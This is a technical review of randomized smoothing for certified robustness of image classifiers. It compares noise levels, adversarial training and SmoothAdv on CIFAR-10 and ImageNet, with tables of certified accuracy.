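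A summary table in the same paper wrongly lists σ = 0.5 as the best choice for r = 2.0 on ImageNet, with 19% certified accuracy and 57% standard accuracy. The largest radius that any model can certify at σ = 0.5 is 1.91. The paper's appendix gives a certified accuracy at r = 2.0 of zero for σ = 0.5 and 19% for σ = 1.0, and Jeong and Shin list the same two figures. The correct standard accuracy for that row is therefore 44%, so certifying a radius of 2.0 lowers standard accuracy by 13 points more than the summary table indicates.

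### Raising the noise level to 3.0

Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models at seven noise levels and smoothed each model with the same noise level used to train it. They report the average certified radius (ACR) and the average radius over only the correctly classified images. Dividing the ACR by this second average gives the approximate share of images that the smoothed classifier gets right.

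| σ | ACR | Mean radius, correct images | Images correct | Worst class | Best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 82% | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 75% | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 64% | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 47% | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 1.50 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 35% | 9.8% | 61.2% |
| 2.00 | 0.38 | 1.40 | 27% | 5.4% | 53.2% |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 18% | 1.2% | 41.0% |

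The mean radius of correctly classified images keeps growing, but much more slowly than σ. It is 2.8σ at the lowest noise level and 0.6σ at the highest. The correct class gets 99.8% of the votes at a radius of 2.8σ and 73% at 0.6σ. Part of the growth comes from selection, since the images that f still classifies correctly at σ = 3.0 are probably the easiest ones.

ACR peaks at around σ = 0.5 to 1.0 and clearly declines at higher σ. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because Jeong and Shin found ACR still rising slightly over that range, from 0.525 to 0.542. With the usual 100,000 noise samples, even a constant classifier would have an ACR of 0.57 at σ = 1.5 and 1.14 at σ = 3.0, higher than the trained models at both noise levels.

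Raising the noise level lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others. The smoothed classifier labels 67% of cats correctly at σ = 0.12 but only 22% at σ = 1.0. This disparity isn't visible in overall accuracy, since the best class is still above 70% at σ = 1.0. Training on 10 or 25 noisy copies of each image per step, instead of one, somewhat narrowed the gap between the best and worst classes. With 50 copies, the gap widened again, and accuracy on the worst class fell to zero at σ = 0.5. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that high noise levels should be used sparingly.

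Some of the accuracy loss arises during training. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) model a noise-trained classifier as one in which every training image influences the labels of the points around it, over a range determined by the noise distribution. They prove that above some noise level, such a classifier can no longer fit every possible labeling of the training set. In their example, a single point of one class lies near eight points of another. The classifier labels all nine correctly when the noise is narrow, but wider noise makes it mislabel the single point because the other eight have more combined influence there.

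An experiment tested the idea on a real network using MNIST digits with random labels. Without noise, the network learned every training label, but its training accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased. Random labels are a severe test because neighboring images usually belong to the same class, but unusual members of a class face the same problem as the lone point.

### When training and smoothing noise differ

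All the models above were trained with the noise later added to their inputs. Cohen and colleagues explain that this helps because, in high dimensions, almost no noisy copy of an image lies close to the original. Noisy and clean images therefore form practically separate populations, and training only on clean images doesn't teach a network to classify noisy ones.

They also derive Gaussian training from an ideal objective, which is to maximize the log probability that f returns the right class under noise, summed over the training images. Each prediction by f is either right or wrong, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow, so they replace it with the network's softmax score for the right class, a confidence between 0 and 1. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the score averaged over the noise is at least as large as the average of the score's logarithm. Ordinary training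 on noisy images maximizes the average of the logarithm, so it raises a lower bound on the approximate objective.

The argument applies when the training noise has the same σ as the smoothing noise. It doesn't involve a target radius, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that training for a chosen radius could do better.

It is common to use the same σ for training and smoothing, a practice that *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) attributes to general intuition. Cohen and colleagues tested it by holding the smoothing noise at σ = 0.5 and varying the training noise. Certified accuracy was lower whenever the two differed, and too little training noise seemed to hurt more than too much. This is one experiment at one smoothing level, but the asymmetry makes sense. A network trained at a higher σ has been trained on a harder version of the task, while one trained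 at a lower σ has to classify inputs with stronger noise than it was trained on.

The reverse experiment fixes the training noise and varies the smoothing noise. Hase (2024) did this in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* with a small four-layer network trained at σ = 0.5, and suggests that the trade-off arises because f classifies more accurately at lower smoothing noise. That raises p_A, but a smaller σ also reduces the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), for any given p_A. Matching the two noise levels is therefore a good default for a whole test set, but not necessarily the best choice for each image. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that certifying every image at the training σ understates what a model can certify.

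The mismatch is largest when a network is trained without noise. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed such networks at several noise levels. The table shows accuracy on the median class, with the worst and best classes in parentheses.

| Smoothing σ | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% (78–96%) | 78% (14–100%) |
| 0.12 | 15% (0–100%) | 52% (0–96%) |
| 0.25 | 0% (0–72%) | 10% (0–82%) |
| 0.50 | 0% (0–98%) | 0% (0–56%) |

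At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a network trained without noise has zero accuracy on more than three quarters of the classes and 98% on one. It evidently assigns nearly every noisy image to that class. When the network is trained with noise, accuracy on the worst class is 67% at σ = 0.12 and 46% at σ = 0.5, so the collapse comes from the lack of noise in training, not from a lack of information in the noisy images.

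Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs. As they raised the smoothing noise, accuracy collapsed at a lower σ for networks trained without noise than for networks trained with it. For the networks trained without noise, accuracy on unattacked images was already falling when smoothing began to resist attacks.

These robustness figures come from running attacks, not from certifying radii, so they may overstate how robust the classifiers are. They still show the trade-off in σ, since with matched noise, accuracy under attack first rises with σ and then declines. Noise-trained networks without smoothing resisted attacks about as well as smoothed ones, especially at low noise levels, but they have no certificate.

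### Why larger images tolerate more noise

The ImageNet networks in the last table retain more of their accuracy at the same σ. At σ = 0.12, the median ImageNet class keeps two thirds of its accuracy, compared with a sixth for the median CIFAR-10 class. The two tasks and networks differ in many ways, but image size alone would produce a difference in this direction.

Cohen and colleagues prove this by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels in a large image, which produces an image with half the width and height. The average of four independent noise values has half their standard deviation, so noise of 2σ in the large image becomes noise of σ in the small one. A classifier for large images can therefore shrink its input and pass it to a classifier for small images. It gets exactly the same votes with twice the noise, so its certified radius is twice as large.

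An experiment with CIFAR-10 agrees closely. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reports results for networks trained separately on images of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8 pixels, at noise levels of 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The highest noise level at which the median image could be certified was 0.5 for the largest images, 0.25 for the middle size and 0.12 for the smallest. This level halved each time the width and height did, but the tested levels are too far apart to confirm the ratio precisely.

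Doubling the certified radius does not always protect against a more visible change. Doubling the width and height of both an image and a faint perturbation spread across it quadruples the number of pixels the perturbation covers and doubles its ℓ2 size. A certificate with twice the radius on the larger image therefore covers the same visible change as the original certificate on the smaller one. A change to a single pixel has the same ℓ2 size in either image, so the doubled radius does protect against a larger change of that kind.

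This also reconciles the result with an impossibility theorem from Yang and colleagues. They prove that no smoothing method that relies only on vote shares can certify ℓ2 radii that grow with the number of dimensions if the smoothed classifier must still distinguish any two inputs a fixed distance apart. The averaging argument does not meet that condition because enlarging two images doubles the distance between them, so the classifier can blur differences that it previously had to preserve.

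### Choosing one noise level for a whole test set

A single σ has to be chosen for a particular radius. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, state that no one noise level performs well at both small and large radii, which is their reason for letting σ vary between inputs. For a fixed σ, a sound procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the target radius r from the size of the perturbations that the system has to withstand, before looking at any results.
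2. List candidate values of σ, leaving out those whose radius cap is below r. In the Gaussian-training results above, the best σ for radii up to 3.0 lay between about r/3 and r.
3. Train a separate base classifier at each candidate σ.
4. Compare certified accuracy at r on held-out images that belong to neither the training set nor the test set, using the same images for every candidate.
5. Fix the winning σ and certify the test set once.

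The held-out images matter because the best of several scores on a test set tends to be too high. This applies to published upper envelopes, which select the best σ at each radius on the test images. The bias is probably small with three or four candidates and 10,000 images, but it grows with more candidates or fewer images. CIFAR-10 has no separate validation set, so the held-out images have to come from its 50,000 training images.

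Noisy accuracy puts a ceiling on certified accuracy, so it can be used to rule out poor candidates without certifying them. One noisy copy of each held-out image is enough to estimate the ceiling. If f classifies 25% of noisy images correctly at σ = 1.0, it can certify at most about 36% of images at r = 0.5. If another candidate already certifies 42% at that radius, f needs no further testing.

Using fewer noise samples can distort the comparison. With 1,000 samples per image instead of 100,000, the radius cap falls from 3.81σ to 2.46σ. The σ = 0.25 model would then score zero at r = 0.75, where its certified accuracy is 25.1% with 100,000 samples. The effect is largest for small σ, because certifying the same radius requires a vote share closer to 100%. One remedy is to compare the observed vote share directly with Φ(r/σ), without a confidence bound. Choosing σ this way doesn't require a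 guarantee, since the final certification provides one.

When two models are nearly tied at r, comparing their accuracy at other radii can help in choosing between them. At r = 0.5, the Gaussian-trained CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.5 certifies 42.8% of images and the one with σ = 0.25 certifies 42.2%, a difference of three images in a sample of 500. The σ = 0.25 model is 11 percentage points more accurate on unperturbed images, but the σ = 0.5 model can certify larger radii. The smaller σ is the better choice for a system that rarely faces attacks.

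The best noise level can change with the training method, so each method needs its own comparison. At r = 0.75, the best of the three noise levels is σ = 0.5 with Gaussian training but σ = 0.25 with consistency training. Certifying the same radius with a smaller σ requires a larger share of the votes, and a consistency-trained network can reach that share because its answers are more consistent under noise.

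## Why a standard adversarially trained model certifies so little

At σ = 0.5, two publicly available adversarially trained ImageNet networks classify fewer than 1% of noisy images correctly. Smoothing them at that level therefore certifies almost nothing, even though adversarial training produces networks that withstand strong attacks. Salman and colleagues also found that adversarially training the base classifier alone did not lead to strong certificates.

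Standard adversarially trained networks certify little because smoothing noise moves each image far outside the small neighborhood where adversarial training makes them reliable. They are not reliable that far out, although a network could in principle be. At much lower noise levels they often remain reliable, and most of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks discussed below certify more than 60% of images at a radius of 0.25.

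### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower its average loss, a measure of how little confidence it gives the correct class. Standard adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst perturbed version of each image:

minimize over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here ℓ is the loss, y is the correct class of image x, and ε is the maximum size of the attacker's perturbation. The inner maximization finds the attacker's perturbation, and the outer minimization trains the model to classify the perturbed image correctly.

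Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent. The attack starts from zero or from a random perturbation and repeats the update

δ ← Π(δ + α∇ℓ(x + δ, y; θ)),

where the gradient ∇ℓ is taken with respect to the perturbation, α is the step size, and Π brings the result back within the permitted set. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, define that set by two conditions: δ must be no larger than ε, and every pixel value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1.

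The step depends on how the attacker's budget is measured. With an ℓ2 bound, the attack usually rescales the gradient to unit length before each step. With an ℓ∞ bound, which limits the change to each coordinate separately, the attack moves every coordinate by α in whichever direction raises the loss. The common ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 lets the attacker change each color value by up to 8 on its 0-to-255 scale.

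Most of the measurements below come from *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*. Its CIFAR-10 networks were trained against ten-step attacks, with a step size of ε/4 for ℓ∞ and ε/8.5 for ℓ2. Its two adversarially trained ImageNet networks were already public.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from 95.2% for an ordinary network to 82.1% with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 and to 81.6% with an ℓ2 bound of 1.0. On ImageNet, it falls from 75.2% to 62.8% with an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 and to 59.8% with an ℓ2 bound of 3.0.

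In return, the network resists attacks up to about the size it trained on. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) wrote that adversarial training was the only method they knew of that a third party had confirmed to improve robustness to small perturbations. They added that the resulting networks remain sensitive to slightly larger perturbations.

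### Noise length and the linear margin

Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a typical length of σ√d, which is far greater than the length of any training perturbation.

| ℓ2 length | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at σ = 0.12 | 6.7 | 47 |
| Noise at σ = 0.25 | 13.9 | 97 |
| Noise at σ = 0.5 | 27.7 | 194 |
| Bounds used in ℓ2 training | 0.5 to 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Longest perturbation in ℓ∞ training | 1.74 (at 8/255) | 6.1 (at 4/255) |

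At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 27.7, about 16 times the 1.74 of the largest perturbation an 8/255 attacker can make. This difference alone does not show that a network trained on the smaller perturbations cannot handle the noise.

This does not follow for a linear classifier, whose certified radius equals the margin m, the distance from the image to the flat boundary, at every σ. Only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is σ however many dimensions the image has, so

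p_A = Φ(m/σ) and σΦ⁻¹(p_A) = m.

With m = 1.0 and σ = 0.5, the classifier correctly labels 97.7% of noisy copies, even though each is about 28 units from the image.

Ford and colleagues use the same relation in reverse. If a linear classifier makes errors on a fraction μ of noisy copies of an image, the nearest error is at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original image. At σ = 0.1, an error rate of 1% therefore means that the nearest error is only 0.23 away, although a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away.

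Experiments on real networks also suggest that perturbation length isn't the whole explanation. Kireev and colleagues adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on perturbations with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.1, then tested them on images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather. The corruptions were about ten times as long as the training perturbations, but adversarial training still raised accuracy on the corrupted images from 74.6% to 83.4%.

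### How far the robustness extends

The linear classifier is one extreme, where robustness near the image carries over to noise of any length. The other extreme is a classifier that is right everywhere within distance 3.0 of an image and wrong everywhere else. No attack smaller than 3.0 can fool it at that image, but its accuracy under noise collapses once the typical noise vector is longer than 3.0, as with the ball-shaped class regions that Mohapatra and colleagues analyze. On CIFAR-10 that happens at about σ = 0.054, so the image gets no correct certificate at σ = 0.5.

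Both classifiers do equally well on the adversarial training objective, which constrains the loss only within distance ε of the training images. Kireev and colleagues point out that Gaussian training, by contrast, lowers the average loss on a sphere of radius σ√d but guarantees nothing about the loss inside it. One of their networks, trained on noise with σ = 0.05, had its lowest loss at almost exactly that noise level and a higher loss on images with either less or more noise.

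Ford and colleagues measured where trained networks fall between the two extremes. For each test image, they compared the noise level at which the error rate reached 1% with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. Most networks came close to the linear relation. Adversarial training increased both quantities but increased the distance more, while Gaussian training had more effect on the tolerated noise. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the linear relation because its nearest errors were farther away than its performance in noise would predict.

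An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was no more accurate on noisy images. Ford and colleagues attribute this to decision boundaries that are far from flat.

They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to argue that better adversarial robustness must come with better performance in noise. By this theorem, if a classifier errs on a fraction μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This bound applies to robustness around noisy images, while adversarial training improves robustness around clean ones, so the theorem does not rule out a collapse at σ = 0.5. The classifier that is right only within distance 3.0 satisfies the theorem because it already misclassifies nearly all noisy copies.

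The two papers also seem to disagree about "large" noise. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to large random perturbations, but *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* cites them for the statement that adversarially trained models are not robust to large Gaussian noise. Most of the apparent conflict comes from the noise levels. Ford and colleagues compare error rates at σ = 0.1, while the second paper considers certification at σ = 0.25 and above.

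### Recent results on random perturbations

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models on seven datasets. It measured the probability that a prediction stays correct when the perturbation is drawn at random from a small region around the image. In most cases, adversarial training improved this probability more than methods designed to improve it.

That result is compatible with a failure at σ = 0.5 because its random perturbations are much smaller. A value drawn uniformly from the range allowed by an 8/255 bound has a standard deviation of 0.018, about one twenty-eighth of 0.5. These perturbations also lie inside the region that the training attacks search.

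A 2026 theorem might seem to promise more. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a lower bound on the probability that a network is right under Gaussian perturbations, and they obtain a weighted form of adversarial training by maximizing it. The bound combines several quantities from information theory, but most of them cancel when it is written out, leaving

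error rate under noise ≤ (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss on any misclassified copy).

A network misclassifies a noisy copy of an input only if it assigns the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss on that copy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A low average loss under noise therefore guarantees a low error rate under the same noise.

Gaussian training is meant to lower the average loss under noise. The 2026 method estimates that average from adversarial examples, giving less weight to the most harmful ones because the attack oversamples them. Standard adversarial training has no such weights, so the guarantee does not apply to it. The guarantee also covers only the noise distribution in the bound, so a result for narrow noise would not extend to σ = 0.5.

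### Accuracy on noisy images

*Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* reports accuracy on noisy inputs at three noise levels. None of the networks in this table were trained on Gaussian noise.

| Network | No noise | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ bound 8/255 | 82.1% | 40.2% | 16.1% | 12.2% |
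| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 bound 1.0 | 81.6% | 47.5% | 21.5% | 14.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.2% | 11.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ bound 4/255 | 62.8% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 bound 3.0 | 59.8% | 9.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The paper's text swaps the two adversarially trained ImageNet networks when it discusses σ = 0.5, but its appendix matches the figures here. The CIFAR-10 figures at σ = 0.5 varied by about ±8 points over five runs, so the gap between 16.1% and 21.5% is not reliable.

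On CIFAR-10, adversarial training clearly helps at σ = 0.25, where the ordinary network is already close to the 10% accuracy of random guessing. On ImageNet, both adversarially trained networks do worse than the ordinary one at σ = 0.25. So the advantage at small noise levels doesn't always last as σ grows, and it can even reverse.

The last row is also hard to reconcile with flat boundaries. If the boundaries were flat and an image were at least 3.0 away from all of them, noise at σ = 0.5 would need a component of at least six standard deviations toward a boundary to cross it. Even with 999 other classes, the network would classify practically every noisy copy correctly. A noisy accuracy of 0.9% would then mean that fewer than 1% of test images had a margin of 3.0, although the network was trained against perturbations of exactly that size.

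The failure may come partly from pixel values absent from training. Under the constraint Kireev and colleagues describe, adversarial training uses only pixel values between 0 and 1. At σ = 0.5, noise pushes a medium-gray value outside that range 32% of the time and a black or white one 52% of the time. Sensitivity to the background may also contribute. On clean images, the pixels that most affect an adversarially trained network's loss trace the object, but with strong noise many background pixels have a large effect too.

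Much of the failure comes from the networks' normalization layers, which rescale internal signals using averages recorded during training. Re-estimating those averages on noisy images restores a large part of the accuracy. The network has therefore learned features that can survive the noise, but they don't help smoothing until the averages are re-estimated.

### Certified accuracy at σ = 0.5

On ImageNet, the adversarially trained networks' low noisy accuracy is enough to explain why they certify so little. Certified accuracy at radius r cannot exceed noisy accuracy divided by Φ(r/σ), so at σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5 the limits are 0.5% for the ℓ∞ network and 1.1% for the ℓ2 network. The Gaussian-trained network of Cohen and colleagues certifies 46% at the same settings.

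For the two CIFAR-10 networks in the table above, the limits at r = 0.5 are 19% and 26%. These are weaker constraints. For comparison, a classifier that always gives the same answer would reach 10%.

The same paper reports certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 for two other CIFAR-10 networks. From its detailed results, one appears to have been trained with an ℓ∞ bound of 12/255 and the other with an ℓ2 bound of 3.0. The table compares them with the paper's own Gaussian-trained network and a classifier that always returns the same class.

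| Base classifier | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 1.75 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 13.8% | 10.5% | 7.7% | 5.1% | 3.8% | 0.154 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 30.4% | 24.0% | 18.4% | 13.5% | 10.6% | 0.367 |
| Gaussian training | 62.1% | 40.4% | 20.8% | 7.7% | 3.4% | 0.494 |
| Constant class | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.191 |

The ℓ∞ network barely beats the constant classifier at r = 0 and r = 0.5, and its average certified radius is lower. Each class makes up 10% of the test set, so one class can contribute at most 10 percentage points of certified accuracy. The network's 10.5% at r = 0.5 is therefore consistent with certifying one favored class and almost nothing else.

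At r = 0.5, at least 14 of the ℓ2 network's 24 percentage points of certified accuracy must come from images outside its most favorable class. It certifies well over half as many images as the Gaussian-trained network at that radius, and more than that network at r = 1.5. At the larger radii, though, one favored class could account for most of its total. So "almost nothing" fairly describes what the ℓ∞ network here and both ImageNet networks certify, but not what a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 perturbations as large as 3.0 certifies.

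### Certified accuracy when small noise is allowed

The results change greatly when σ can be smaller. The paper also reports results from a certification procedure that chooses σ for each image from eight values between 0.12 and 1.0. The table shows all ten adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, without repair of their normalization layers, and two networks for comparison.

| Training | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 |
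|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.6% | 18.6% | 10.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.7% | 63.0% | 28.8% | 18.0% | 5.0% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 74.5% | 66.6% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 2.9% |
| ℓ∞, 12/255 | 69.5% | 63.1% | 35.7% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 58.5% | 53.4% | 31.5% | 16.7% | 7.4% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 71.6% | 61.2% | 22.2% | 12.3% | 9.5% |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 81.1% | 74.0% | 43.8% | 17.3% | 1.8% |
| ℓ2, 1.25 | 78.3% | 72.6% | 44.9% | 26.0% | 8.2% |
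| ℓ2, 1.5 | 75.3% | 69.8% | 48.4% | 26.4% | 6.9% |
| ℓ2, 2.5 | 61.2% | 57.4% | 42.3% | 26.6% | 7.3% |
| ℓ2, 3.0 | 64.5% | 60.6% | 45.7% | 28.5% | 7.2% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 79.5% | 71.8% | 60.2% | 36.0% | 7.0% |

At r = 0.25, eight of the ten adversarially trained networks certify between 60% and 74% of images, and the other two certify 53% and 57%. The best two certify slightly more than the Gaussian-trained network, and all ten certify far more than the ordinary one. Adversarially trained networks therefore do have meaningful certified robustness at some noise levels.

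These figures are not directly comparable with results at a single fixed σ, because choosing σ for each image raises them, as it does for the Gaussian-trained network. Letting σ depend on the image also complicates the guarantee. Smoothing all images at σ = 0.12 would probably certify fewer of them.

For the network trained with an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, certified accuracy falls from 61.2% at r = 0.25 to 22.2% at r = 0.5, while the Gaussian-trained network loses less than 12 points. This sharp drop suggests that the first network's certified accuracy depends heavily on the smallest noise level, σ = 0.12. With 100,000 samples, no image can get a radius above 0.46 at that level, so every certificate at r = 0.5 must come from a σ of at least 0.25.

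Certifying r = 0.25 at σ = 0.12 requires f to classify 98% of noisy copies correctly. This noise has length 6.7, several times longer than the perturbations used in training, so a network that meets the requirement is robust well beyond its training region, but not as far as σ = 0.5 requires. Training on larger ℓ2 perturbations seems to extend this robustness, since certified accuracy at r = 1.0 rises from 12.3% to 28.5% as the training bound grows from 0.5 to 3.0. The ℓ∞ networks show no such trend.

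At r = 2.0, all ten networks have a certified accuracy below the 10% that a constant classifier would achieve. The network with the smallest ℓ2 bound has the highest, 9.5%, and its certified accuracy falls only from 12.3% at r = 1.0 to 9.1% at r = 2.25. A network that assigned most of the heavily noisy images to one class would also produce a nearly flat curve close to 10%, so this network's high ranking at large radii probably does not indicate robustness.

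On ImageNet, the same procedure certifies 31.2% of images at r = 0.25 for the ℓ∞ network, 41.6% for the ℓ2 network and 36.8% for the ordinary one. At r = 0.5, these figures fall to 4.0%, 11.8% and 5.0%. Small noise levels therefore make many ImageNet certificates possible at r = 0.25, but adversarial training contributes little. The 500 images used here seem easier than those in Cohen and colleagues' sample, since the public Gaussian-trained network for σ = 0.5 certifies 68% of them at r = 0, compared with 57% in the original paper.

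### The base classifier's own resistance to attack

An adversarially trained network can have certified accuracy this low and still be hard to attack. The certificate concerns g, whose answer at σ = 0.5 depends on f's predictions for noisy images about 28 units from the original on CIFAR-10 and 194 units on ImageNet. An attacker who can change the image by at most 0.5 can reach practically none of the samples in g's vote.

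The classifier that is right only within distance 3.0 resists every attack below that size but gets no correct certificates at σ = 0.5. Accuracy under strong noise is therefore a poor test of whether a defense works. Ford and colleagues recommend testing defenses on noisy images because several that later proved ineffective had also failed to improve accuracy in Gaussian noise. But adversarially trained networks would also fail that test on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, where they are less accurate on noisy images than the ordinary network.

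## Adversarial training that includes the smoothing noise

Adversarial training raises certified accuracy when the training images include the smoothing noise. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with SmoothAdv (Salman et al., 2019) reached a certified accuracy of 58% at a radius of 0.5 and 38% at 1.0, compared with 43% and 22% for training with Gaussian noise alone. Standard adversarially trained networks certify so little at σ = 0.5 because their training lacks the noise, not because it is adversarial.

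### Attacking the smoothed classifier

Gradient attacks don't work directly on the smoothed classifier g, because a tiny change to the image almost never changes which class wins. Salman and colleagues therefore attack a softer version of it. The last layer of the network outputs F(x), a list of probabilities with one entry per class, and f returns the class with the highest entry. The soft smoothed classifier averages these probabilities over the noise η:

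G(x) = E[F(x + η)], where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

This average changes gradually as the image changes, so it has a useful gradient. For an image x with correct class y, the attack searches for an image x′ within ℓ2 distance ε of x that maximizes

−log E[F(x′ + η)_y],

where F(x′ + η)_y is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It thus looks for the point where the correct class has the lowest average probability.

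Cohen and colleagues had earlier tried a similar objective, E[−log F(x′ + η)_y], which takes the logarithm before averaging, and found it ineffective. An example with two classes shows why the order matters. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on nine of ten noisy copies of image A and one in a million on the tenth, and 0.4 on every noisy copy of image B. The older objective is 1.48 for A and 0.92 for B, so an attack that maximizes it selects A, where 90% of g's votes are still correct. The SmoothAdv objective is 0.21 for A and 0.92 for B, so maximizing it selects B, where every vote goes to the wrong class.

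One conference reviewer of the paper by Salman and colleagues saw the new objective as little more than a bug fix. Another noted that it is closely related to Expectation over Transformation, an earlier attack that averages over random changes to an image.

To estimate the expectation, the attack draws m noise vectors and follows the gradient of

−log((1/m) Σ F(x′ + ηᵢ)_y).

Salman and colleagues used between one and eight noise vectors in training and up to 128 when testing trained models. Against the Gaussian-trained models, the attack with one noise vector was weaker than an ordinary attack on f, but it grew stronger with more vectors, up to about 128.

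### One training step

For each training image, SmoothAdv does the following:

1. Draw m noise vectors.
2. Starting from the clean image, take T attack steps, using the same m noise vectors to estimate the gradient each time and keeping the total change within ε.
3. Add each of the m noise vectors to the attacked image.
4. Update the network's parameters so that it classifies these m noisy copies correctly.

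CERTIFY works the same way on an adversarially trained network as on any other, so a weak attack during training can lower the certified accuracy but cannot invalidate a certificate.

With a single noise vector, the average has one term, so the order of averaging and taking the logarithm no longer matters. The attack searches for the perturbation of the noisy image x + η that most increases f's loss, and the network trains on the result. This is standard adversarial training with noisy images in place of clean ones. It makes the network robust around the noisy images on which f's predictions count as votes for g. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, these images lie about 28 units from the original.

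### Attacking with and without the noise

Salman and colleagues tested how much the noise matters by comparing SmoothAdv with two forms of adversarial training that attack f on the clean image. They call these vanilla PGD (projected gradient descent) and vanilla PGD+noise.

| Method | Noise present during the attack | Noise in the training image |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla PGD | no | no |
| Vanilla PGD+noise | no | yes |
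| SmoothAdv | yes | yes |
| Gaussian training | no attack | yes |

The three adversarial methods used two attack steps and one noise vector. The attack size ε was 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 or 2.0, and the noise level σ was 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. At each radius, the researchers plotted each method's best certified accuracy over all these settings.

SmoothAdv outperformed both vanilla PGD and PGD+noise. Salman and colleagues present the results as curves without stating the gaps in numbers. They describe the advantage over vanilla PGD as noticeable at every radius, but say only that SmoothAdv is more robust overall than PGD+noise.

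The certified accuracy of vanilla PGD is lower here, but not zero. Choosing the best σ at each radius raises it, because small radii allow σ = 0.12.

The comparison with PGD+noise is more informative because both methods train on attacked images with Gaussian noise, and with one noise vector they differ only in whether the attack accounts for that noise. A perturbation that fools f on the clean image may have no special effect on a noisy copy far from it. If so, PGD+noise is little more than Gaussian training on slightly shifted images.

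This experiment used a single noise vector, so it cannot show whether taking the logarithm after averaging helps in training. A separate experiment gives some indirect evidence that it does, since models trained with more noise vectors tended to certify more images.

*Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* proves that training on noisy inputs cannot be expected to help without further assumptions about the data distribution, and it describes distributions for which it does help. The evidence that training with noise helps on images is therefore experimental.

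### The gain over Gaussian training

The table shows the best certified accuracy at each radius on CIFAR-10. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) is an attack that searches for the closest misclassified image, whereas projected gradient descent searches for the image with the highest loss within a fixed distance.

| Training | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
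| Gaussian | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| SmoothAdv with PGD, T = 2, m = 1 | 69% | 50% | 40% | 28% | 17% | 12% |
| SmoothAdv with DDN, T = 2, m = 1 | 69% | 53% | 45% | 35% | 26% | 18% |
| SmoothAdv, all settings | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% | 29% | 18% |

The PGD row uses the same settings as the comparison with vanilla PGD. Its gain over Gaussian training is less than half of the full gain at r = 0.5 and r = 1.0. Switching to DDN adds much of the rest, even with two steps and one noise vector.

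The Gaussian figure at r = 2.0 is probably too low. The appendix of the same paper gives 10% for the σ = 1.0 model, as do Jeong and Shin. Using 10% reduces the gain at that radius from 11 points to 8.

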